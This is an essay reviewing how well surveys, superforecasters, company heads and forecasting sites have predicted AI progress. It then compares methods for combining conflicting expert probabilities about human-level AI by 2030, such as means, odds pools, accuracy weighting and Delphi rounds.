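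The 2022 survey did much worse. The table gives some of Alexander's judgements.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
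| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

He found that nine of the 2022 milestones had come early and none late. But he graded the answers about a year after the researchers gave them, when a task expected in 2027 could not yet be late. Stronger evidence against the forecasts is that eight of the nine came when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. With 32 tasks, a well-calibrated group should have had about three such surprises at most.

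AI could already do some of the tasks when AI Impacts asked about them, which may have confused the researchers it surveyed. But about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT could do five others that they had expected to be four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard task, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved later by three years. If people do answer this way, the 2016 group did well partly because "about six years" happened to be right in 2016.

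Most of the 2023 forecasts aren't due yet. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model on its own, and today's coding agents can very probably do both. The forecasts for mathematics look far worse. Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

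In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, and doing so could take years. Even if the solution is wrong, AI seems to have solved many lesser open problems by October, decades before most researchers thought it would.

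### Panel experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among many other things, how well AI would do on four tests by mid-2025. When it scored the forecasts in 2025, it checked the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
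|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the forecasting tournament had thought this very unlikely, especially the superforecasters. Across the whole tournament, which also covered topics like climate and nuclear weapons, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, so their general skill doesn't seem to have helped with AI.

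AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades public predictions. It lists AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a "hit" for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, who had a bet about it with Paul Christiano. When they agreed the bet in 2021, Yudkowsky gave the medal at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the higher number, but he too thought it would probably not happen.

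The institute's current panel, LEAP, has also underestimated the pace of progress on several questions. In spring 2026, its members forecast the length of the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Most of the increase that panelists had expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred within three weeks of the survey's opening.

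On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert on the panel forecast a score of 14% for the end of 2026, but the institute found that a model had already reached 33%. The institute cautions that the scores may come from different sets of problems, and Todd, who sits on the panel, gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025. The size of the miss is therefore uncertain, but the median forecast was well below both reported scores.

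Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the claim that almost everybody underestimated AI is convenient for him. But he also publishes his own errors. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was at 94% by September 2026.

He blames part of this on people expecting test scores to rise in a straight line. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a right answer double at regular intervals. Over six doublings, a model that starts at 2% would rise to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%. Someone who saw the first step and added two points each time would expect it to reach only 14%. So forecasters can know the recent results and still predict far too little progress.

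### Company heads

Company heads have mostly made the opposite mistake. In March 2024, Musk wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year," meaning by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim as missed, which is fair on any ordinary reading, since the models of 2025 still failed at many things most adults can do.

His other well-known date is 2029, three years from now. *Timeline of AI timelines* says he told Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, in May 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029. His actual words were weaker: "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong.

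Altman's prediction is harder to grade. In January 2025 he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too. Companies did start using agents in 2025, but there is little sign that agents changed the output of many firms. But Altman wrote "may" without giving a probability, and if he meant a 30% chance, he wasn't wrong.

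Amodei made a more specific forecast in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. By September, when the six months were up, large companies' public estimates were around 25–30%, according to Keenable. Even at Anthropic, the share was just over 80% in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, and above 90% by November. The 90% forecast therefore took between 14 and 20 months to come true at the company where it had the best chance.

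Todd thinks it would have been quite accurate to assume that whatever company heads promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits that rule, at the slow end or a bit beyond it.

It's unclear how to use the rule to correct a longer forecast. If company heads tend to be about a year late, Hassabis's "2028 or 2029" becomes 2029 or 2030. If things tend to take three times as long as they predict, his two to three years become six to nine, which means 2032 to 2035. We can't tell which correction is better from the few forecasts that have come due, because they were all short, and the two corrections give similar results for short forecasts.

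Lists of famous predictions also make company heads look worse than they are. AI Forecast Ledger, which chooses "the loudest" claims, had settled only five by September 2026, and four were misses. One was Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site grades this by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth was a good reason not to follow Hinton's advice, but it doesn't settle whether software could read scans better than people by 2021, which is what he predicted.

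Some bold predictions by people in the industry have come true. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus was right that Musk's date for superhuman AI was far too early, so anyone who trusted only one side would have been wrong about one of these forecasts.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher outside the companies, made a small mistake like Marcus's. In 2023 she predicted that language models might learn to solve a particular word puzzle by 2025, but would probably still fail at similar ones that are easy for people. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marks that prediction as false and says she underestimated the models. Few critics check their old predictions like this, so it is hard to compare sceptics as a group with anyone else.

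### Independent forecasters

The best test of forecasters who expect human-level AI soon is a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter, which asked for predictions about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Some of them may work for AI companies, since 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI. Most were fairly junior.

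| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
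| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the experts' forecasts for 2026, although the forecasters had some help. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had much less of the increase left to predict.

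Their one overestimate of a test score may have been partly due to flaws in the test. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. Those make up 16% of the test, so a model that solved every problem without cheating might have scored only about 84%.

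The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is more ambitious because it describes a whole sequence of events. Todd, citing the group's own assessment from August 2026, says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

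Most of the *AI 2027* team had later median forecasts than the scenario itself, so progress falling slightly behind it doesn't mean that they expected too much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested treating it as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The group graded its own work and was probably somewhat generous, but the revenue figure and most of the test scores are public.

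Its dates have moved more than this record might suggest. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. During 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, most of all after METR's November report. Good forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that moves by several years and back within twelve months can't have been very certain at any point.

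Forecasters on Metaculus have also moved their estimates in both directions. One question there is when a "weakly general" AI will exist, defined as a single system that can pass the SAT (an American school exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. In spring 2023 the median forecast was around 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 it was August 2028. Current models could probably do most of these things separately, so the later date may have more to do with whether anyone will test one system on all of them.

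Sandkühler and colleagues report that Metaculus's median forecast for a harder definition of AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus's median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032.

Metaculus has a record on AI, though a weaker one than it has overall. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened, but by less on AI (a score difference of 0.88) than on all questions (1.25). He points out that the AI questions may have been harder.

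### From test scores to human-level AI

In Epoch AI's data on forecasts of AI in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. These results don't support the conclusion that people who forecast AI well in 2025 will also be right about human-level AI.

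People who agree about test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree partly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. If both correctly forecast next year's scores, we still won't know which of them is right about 2040.

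The misses also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one mistake could have caused most of them. A model that gets better at reasoning tends to improve at mathematics, programming and computer use at once, so a superforecaster who didn't foresee reasoning models would have forecast too low on nearly every test.

Test scores also mostly cover what AI is already good at. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in text and coding, but more slowly in robotics and playing games. HLMI requires machines to do everything, so its date depends most on the abilities that improve slowest. A forecaster could predict every mathematics score perfectly and still expect a robot that can rewire a house far too early.

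Forecasters have overestimated some economic measures and underestimated others. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, people got most benchmarks about right and underestimated revenue by almost half. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd.

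He also notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Even $100 billion of revenue is about a third of 1% of American output. So forecasts that AI companies would sell far more have done well, and so have forecasts that most workplaces would carry on as before.

The record is strong evidence against one kind of argument for a late date. If a researcher expected human-level AI in the 2040s because she thought AI would need decades to do original mathematics, she should now choose an earlier date. The record doesn't affect the forecast of someone who always expected high test scores but thinks learning on the job or working with physical objects will take much longer.

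Nobody knows whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. Levermore looked for evidence and found none either way, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be among the first forecasts of something close to human-level AI that can be checked. If it is wrong, that will count against Anthropic's judgement about timing, but it will be very little help in deciding whether 2030 or 2045 is the better guess.

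## How to combine conflicting expert judgements

None of the groups has a good enough record for us to ignore the others, so anyone who needs a probability for human-level AI has to combine conflicting forecasts. The result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose three groups were asked in the same month, using the same definition, whether human-level AI will exist by the end of 2030. Company staff give it a 60% chance, published researchers 15% and superforecasters 10%. The usual formulas for combining these answers give 15%, 24% or 28%. Depending on how much we trust the staff, the result can then range from 12% to 37%.

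### What an outsider can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how somebody who can't judge a technical question can still have good reasons to believe one expert over another. He discusses five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own view and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including the judgements behind degrees and other credentials
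- their interests and biases
- their track records

An expert's interests are only one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for deciding which expert to trust. Goldman thinks an outsider may put more trust in the unbiased expert if she has excellent evidence that the other is biased and no other reason to prefer either. In the debate about AI, she usually has other reasons, and people on both sides have something to gain. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding. Such a bias would make agreement among colleagues weaker evidence than it seems, and an outsider would struggle to notice it.

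Outsiders find it hard to judge experts' arguments because so many of the premises are technical, but they can sometimes tell who is doing better in a debate. If one expert can answer every point her rival makes and the rival can't answer hers, she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. A reader could check whether people who predict human-level AI by 2028 have a reply to the point about learning on the job, and whether sceptics have a reply to the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

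Credentials don't help much here. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the same Turing Award, and they disagree about where current methods lead.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence an outsider can get. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there can look up and check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't. Human-level AI arrives only once, so outsiders have to judge experts by their forecasts of smaller things.

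*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether methods like Goldman's can reliably take an outsider from doubt to a better-justified judgement. That pessimism may be justified if the aim is to decide which expert is right, but a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for human-level AI needs only a rough probability. If it refuses to choose one, it will usually carry on as if the probability were zero.

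### When equals disagree

Philosophers study a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks both friends should treat the two answers as roughly equally likely. He also thinks two meteorologists with the same data and equally good records should move their forecasts closer together if one gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%.

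Adam Elga, who also defends giving equals equal weight, imagines that you and a friend are equally good at seeing which horse won a race, and that you both judge a long series of close finishes. If you were 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, you would eventually become very confident that you were the better judge, even though nobody had ever checked a result. Elga finds this absurd, because disagreement alone can't show you that the other person is making the mistakes.

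Much of this debate is about a principle called Independence. According to *From Independence to Conciliationism*, it requires people to set aside the reasoning behind their own belief when they decide how seriously to take someone else's. A superforecaster who gives 10% therefore can't dismiss the company staff as unreliable just because they gave 60%. She would need another reason, such as their shares in the company or their past forecasts.

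In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly argues that giving each opinion equal weight leaves out the evidence itself. He imagines a mathematician who has found a correct proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to several colleagues separately, and each says it is wrong. She should become less confident, because she might have missed a mistake. But she still has the proof, which is very strong evidence, and it would be odd if only her colleagues' opinions now counted. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, requires people to weigh the original evidence together with what others made of it.

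Kelly seems to be right about people who can understand some of the evidence, while giving experts equal weight is a sensible starting point for those who can't. A reader who understands METR's work on the pace of progress at Anthropic can use it directly, as well as counting how many experts hold each view. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey answered in December 2024, so she can reasonably adjust their forecast for what METR found in November 2026. But Anthropic's staff already knew most of it when they made their own forecasts, so adjusting those too would mostly count the same evidence twice.

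The three groups in the invented case aren't equals in Christensen's sense. The staff have seen unreleased models, and the superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. Any weighting, including a third for each group, therefore needs a defence.

### The median, the mean and the odds

The median is the middle answer, in this case the researchers' 15%. Its advantage is that nobody can move it much by exaggerating. If the staff said 99% instead of 60%, the median would still be 15%. But it would also stay at 15% if they had excellent reasons for saying 99%. With only three groups, using the median means adopting one group's opinion.

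The mean, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where each *p* is one group's probability and *n* is the number of groups. Here it is (60% + 15% + 10%) / 3, or about 28%.

The best argument for the mean starts from an outsider who doesn't know which expert to trust. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who puts an event at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. Suppose the outsider thinks each is equally likely to be the reliable one, and would adopt the reliable expert's number if she knew who that was. Her own probability should then be half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%.

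*Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) defends the mean on grounds of accuracy. One fact in its favour is that the mean's squared error, the quantity behind the Brier score, is never larger than the average of the individual forecasters' squared errors. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the three groups' squared errors average 0.56 and the mean's is 0.51. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.13 and 0.08. So using the mean is a better policy than picking a group at random, whatever happens.

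The geometric mean of odds, or odds pool, takes a little more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen:

o = p / (1 − p)

The pooled odds are

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O). The three groups' odds are 1.5, 0.176 and 0.111. Multiplying them gives 0.0294, the cube root of that is 0.309, and 0.309/1.309 is about 24%.

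*aggregating forecasts* explains why it is better to take the geometric mean of odds than of probabilities. Suppose Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. Their odds are 4 and 99, and the geometric mean of those odds is 19.9, or a 95.2% chance of rain. The geometric mean of their probabilities would be 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't add up to 100%.

The odds pool also has an advantage when new evidence arrives. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) objects to Elga's account of equal weight because the result can depend on whether people compromise before or after learning something new. The mean has this problem too. Suppose all three groups learn of a result that is four times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Each group should then multiply its odds of arrival by 2030 by four.

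| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61% | 53% |
| Odds pool | 55% | 55% |

It is hard to see why the order should matter. But the odds pool gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 10%, the odds pool would have fallen from 24% to 3%, and the mean only from 28% to 25%. A single group that answered 0% would bring the odds pool to zero. Giving a group that much influence is reasonable if it knows something decisive, but dangerous if it is just overconfident.

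The odds pool has done slightly better in practice than the median or the mean. On about 850 settled questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of forecasters' odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues also found that the odds pool beat the other two, using 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about world politics. On Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the mean's score to 0.122, a bigger improvement than changing the formula produced. That is a good reason to give less weight to a survey that is almost two years old, whichever formula one uses.

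### How far to trust the interested group

In the invented case, choosing between the mean and the odds pool changes the answer by four points. The policy on the staff's financial stake matters much more. The table shows four such policies, with two sets of invented weights for the one that weights by accuracy, listed in the order staff, researchers, superforecasters.

| Policy | Mean | Odds pool |
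|---|---|---|
| Treat all three groups equally | 28% | 24% |
| Exclude the staff | 12.5% | 12% |
| Halve the staff's odds | 23% | 20% |
| Weight by past accuracy, if the staff did worst (20%, 30%, 50%) | 22% | 18% |
| Weight by past accuracy, if the staff did best (50%, 30%, 20%) | 37% | 32% |
| Count the staff twice for their inside knowledge | 36% | 31% |

Excluding people with a financial stake is the simplest policy and the hardest to manipulate. A judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear its case, however honest she is, so nobody has to estimate how biased she would have been. The policy makes most sense when the people excluded know nothing that the others don't. AI companies' staff do have knowledge that others lack, so excluding them removes useful information as well as bias.

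Excluding company staff is also difficult to do fairly. Anyone who does so should also exclude professors with start-ups and sceptics who are raising money for a rival method, and might not have many experts left. The result would also depend on which independent people replaced the staff. If they were forecasters like the members of the AI Futures Project, and they also gave 60%, the mean would return to 28%. The drop to 12% therefore comes from removing the only group with a high number, and is weak evidence of what independent people think.

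Halving the staff's odds is an attempt to correct for their bias while still using their forecast as evidence. A 60% chance means odds of 3 to 2, and halving them gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. This is the right correction if a financial stake typically makes people double their odds.

The factor of two is a guess. Dividing the odds by four would bring the mean down to 17%. Dividing them by more than about ten would bring it below 12.5%, the figure the reader would get by ignoring the staff. She would then be treating their prediction that human-level AI is near as a reason to think it isn't. She can get almost any answer she likes by changing the factor, so she should choose it before seeing the forecasts and apply a similar correction to sceptics with a stake.

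Weighting experts by past accuracy avoids judging their motives. A financial stake matters only if it makes someone's forecasts worse, and that should show up in her results. The best-developed version of this method is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft University of Technology. Engineers and scientists have used it for questions such as how radiation would spread after a nuclear accident.

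Each expert first answers some test questions to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each quantity she gives a value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one that has a 95% chance of being high enough. Cooke's method then scores her in two ways:

- Her calibration score depends on how plausible her results would be if her stated probabilities were right. The true value should fall outside her 90% range about once in ten questions. If it did so six times in ten, the chance of such a bad result from a well-calibrated expert would be about 1 in 7,000, and her score would be close to zero.
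- Her information score is higher when her ranges are narrower. Someone who says that a city has between one and 100 million inhabitants will be right, but not very useful.

Multiplying the two scores gives an expert's weight in a linear pool. An expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight, no matter how famous she is.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. But equal weights were better calibrated on the questions used for checking. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, which are useful only if they still reflect the real uncertainty. Cooke was testing his own method, though 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely by chance.

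The main obstacle for AI timelines is a shortage of test questions that have known answers and require skills that carry over to forecasting human-level AI. Recent questions about mathematics tests would count heavily against superforecasters. Questions about the deadlines that company heads have set would count against the heads, and perhaps unfairly against their staff, who have hardly any record as a group. Someone choosing questions honestly could therefore arrive at either set of weights in the table, which give means of 22% and 37%.

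Whoever writes the test questions would have a lot of influence over the answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which seems especially important here. A fair test would need to cover robotics, office work and adoption as well as benchmarks, and its writers would have to set the questions before knowing which group would do well on them.

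Instead of excluding the staff, one could give them extra weight for their inside knowledge of AI research, which METR's investigation at Anthropic largely confirmed. If the staff count twice, the mean rises to 36% and the median jumps from 15% to 37.5%, halfway between 15% and 60%. The median can be this unstable because there are so few groups.

The case against relying on AI company staff is that they don't know what will happen over the next four years. They can't tell how long robots will take to match human hands, or whether a chip shortage will slow everyone down.

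It may be better to split the question so that each group answers the part it knows most about. Suppose the staff think there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do AI research on its own by the end of 2028. Suppose that researchers in other areas think human-level AI would then have a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a 5% chance otherwise. The combined probability is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

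This gives the staff full credit for knowing their own work without treating that knowledge as decisive on everything else. It also shows where the groups disagree. If the staff accepted the 40% and 5%, they could not defend their original 60%, because even certainty about AI research would justify only 40%.

### Why many voices may count as few

Whether a survey of 1,580 researchers is much more reliable than one of 20 company staff depends on how independent the researchers' mistakes are. If they have all read the same papers and make the same wrong assumption, surveying more of them won't remove the error.

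Suppose that each of *n* people's errors has the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With *m* fully independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,580 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,580/158.9, or about ten.

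| Correlation between errors | What 1,580 respondents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 independent people |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

Surveying ten times as many researchers would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, even an infinite number would provide only as much information as ten independent researchers.

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are, and nobody can measure this directly until the outcome is known. Experts can disagree widely even if their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.1 means that only a tenth of the variance in their errors comes from something they share, so their answers could still be decades apart. But the correlation probably isn't zero, since researchers go to the same conferences and use the same benchmarks. Most forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, which is a good example of a shared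 error.

Company staff's judgements may well be more correlated, because they share an employer, internal data and often a reason for joining. If the correlation among the 1,334 Anthropic employees who answered the company's poll were 0.3, their answers would carry about as much information as those of three independent people. Combining the groups by headcount would then be a mistake, because a company could increase its influence by hiring. Counting each group as a single judgement is crude, but usually less misleading.

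Goldman reaches a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even if they are all as reliable as he is. The same may be true of a follower who agrees with him only 80% or even 40% of the time. An outsider who has heard the guru should give her agreement weight only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong.

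Someone who follows another expert's view can add useful evidence by checking it, either by doing her own experiment or by going through the expert's reasons and looking for objections he missed. So when ten commentators predict human-level AI by 2030, a reader should find out how many of them have done more than extend METR's chart. The same applies to ten sceptics who all cite AAAI's 76% figure.

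### Extremising, Delphi rounds and surprisingly popular answers

Some methods try to get more out of a group than an average can. Extremising moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. The reason for doing so is that each forecaster may hold back because she knows only part of the story. If five people have five different reasons to think that something is unlikely, and each gives it 20%, someone who knew all five reasons might say 5%. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than one:

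O′ = O^a

Satopää and colleagues found that extremising improved the odds pool on their political questions, and that the best value of *a* was between about 1.2 and 3.9. In the invented case, the lower value turns 24% into 20% and the higher turns it into 1%, a range far too wide to be much use. On the Metaculus questions, an *a* of 2.5 made the forecasts slightly worse.

There is also less reason to extremise AI forecasts. Extremising works best when forecasters have different pieces of evidence that all point the same way. AI forecasters share much of their public evidence and disagree about what it means, so extremising would make the pooled forecast more confident with little justification.

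The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. They answer anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with somebody famous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used three rounds with 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They point out that the rounds can separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by misread definitions.

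In a 1999 review of Delphi experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. This is encouraging, but most such experiments used questions whose answers the organisers could check, and forecasting human-level AI is a very different task. Participants may also converge because they are tired of disagreeing. Saeri and colleagues caution that their own panel's averages summarise experts' beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

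A Delphi study of AI timelines would still be well worth running. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey would see their dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour side by side, read their colleagues' reasons and answer again. That might close much of the 56-year gap between the two, and it would show which dates moved.

Surprisingly popular voting is meant for questions on which a well-informed minority is right. Organisers ask people for their own answer and how they think others will answer, then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no" but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and it wins even if most people voted "yes". Dražen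 Prelec and colleagues reported in 2017 that the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting on a range of factual questions.

Suppose that 30% of researchers expected human-level AI by 2030 but that researchers on average thought only 15% of their colleagues did. "Yes" would then be the surprisingly popular answer. That might be because people who know more about recent progress expect it sooner, but it might also be because researchers keep quiet about early dates for fear of looking foolish, or rarely discuss the subject. The method works for a quiz question about the capital of Pennsylvania because some people know the answer. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so success on quiz questions is weak evidence that the method would work here.

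### When not to pool

All of these formulas assume that everyone is forecasting the same event. That was true by design in the invented case, but it is rarely true of published forecasts. If the staff meant AI that can do desk work and the researchers meant HLMI, which includes physical tasks, the mean of 60% and 15% would still be 37.5%, but it wouldn't be a probability of either event.

The two groups might not disagree. If the staff think that AI capable of all desk work by 2030 would have a one in four chance of also handling every physical task by then, their probability for HLMI is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, the same as the researchers'. In that case, averaging the original 60% and 15% would give a higher probability for HLMI than either group believes.

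Forecasts under different definitions can still be useful together. HLMI can't arrive before AI that does all desk work, so a researcher who gives HLMI 15% should give the easier milestone at least 15%. To learn more, someone has to ask her how likely the harder milestone is if the easier one arrives. Surveys seldom include this question, although the answer would often be more informative than another date. Readers also need to convert forecasts that assume arrival before 2100, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, before combining them with forecasts that don't make that assumption.

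Even when the definitions match, a single number can hide how much the groups disagree. Nobody in the invented case believes the pooled figure of 28%. The staff think human-level AI by 2030 is more likely than not and the other groups think it is unlikely, probably because they have different views about whether AI will speed up AI research. In a few years one of those views will look much better than the other. The pooled number is best understood as a summary of present ignorance, not as a forecast of moderate progress.

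Whether the spread matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $20 million if human-level AI arrives by 2030. It is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. All three groups' estimates are above that, so there is no need to pool them. If the precaution would save only $3 million, the probability has to be above 33%, and only the staff would buy it. The mean of the three groups' estimates is 28%, which is too low, but counting the staff twice raises it to 36%. The decision then depends on how much weight the staff deserve, and anyone who reports a pooled probability without the weights hides the most important judgement.

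An insurer setting a premium has to use one number, and the equal-weight mean or odds pool is a defensible choice. It should publish the separate forecasts too, so that others can apply their own weights. For governments, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do when they plan for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest deciding in advance which events would force a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. People who give human-level AI by 2030 a 10% chance and those who give it 60% could agree on such a list, and both would learn something if one of the events happened.
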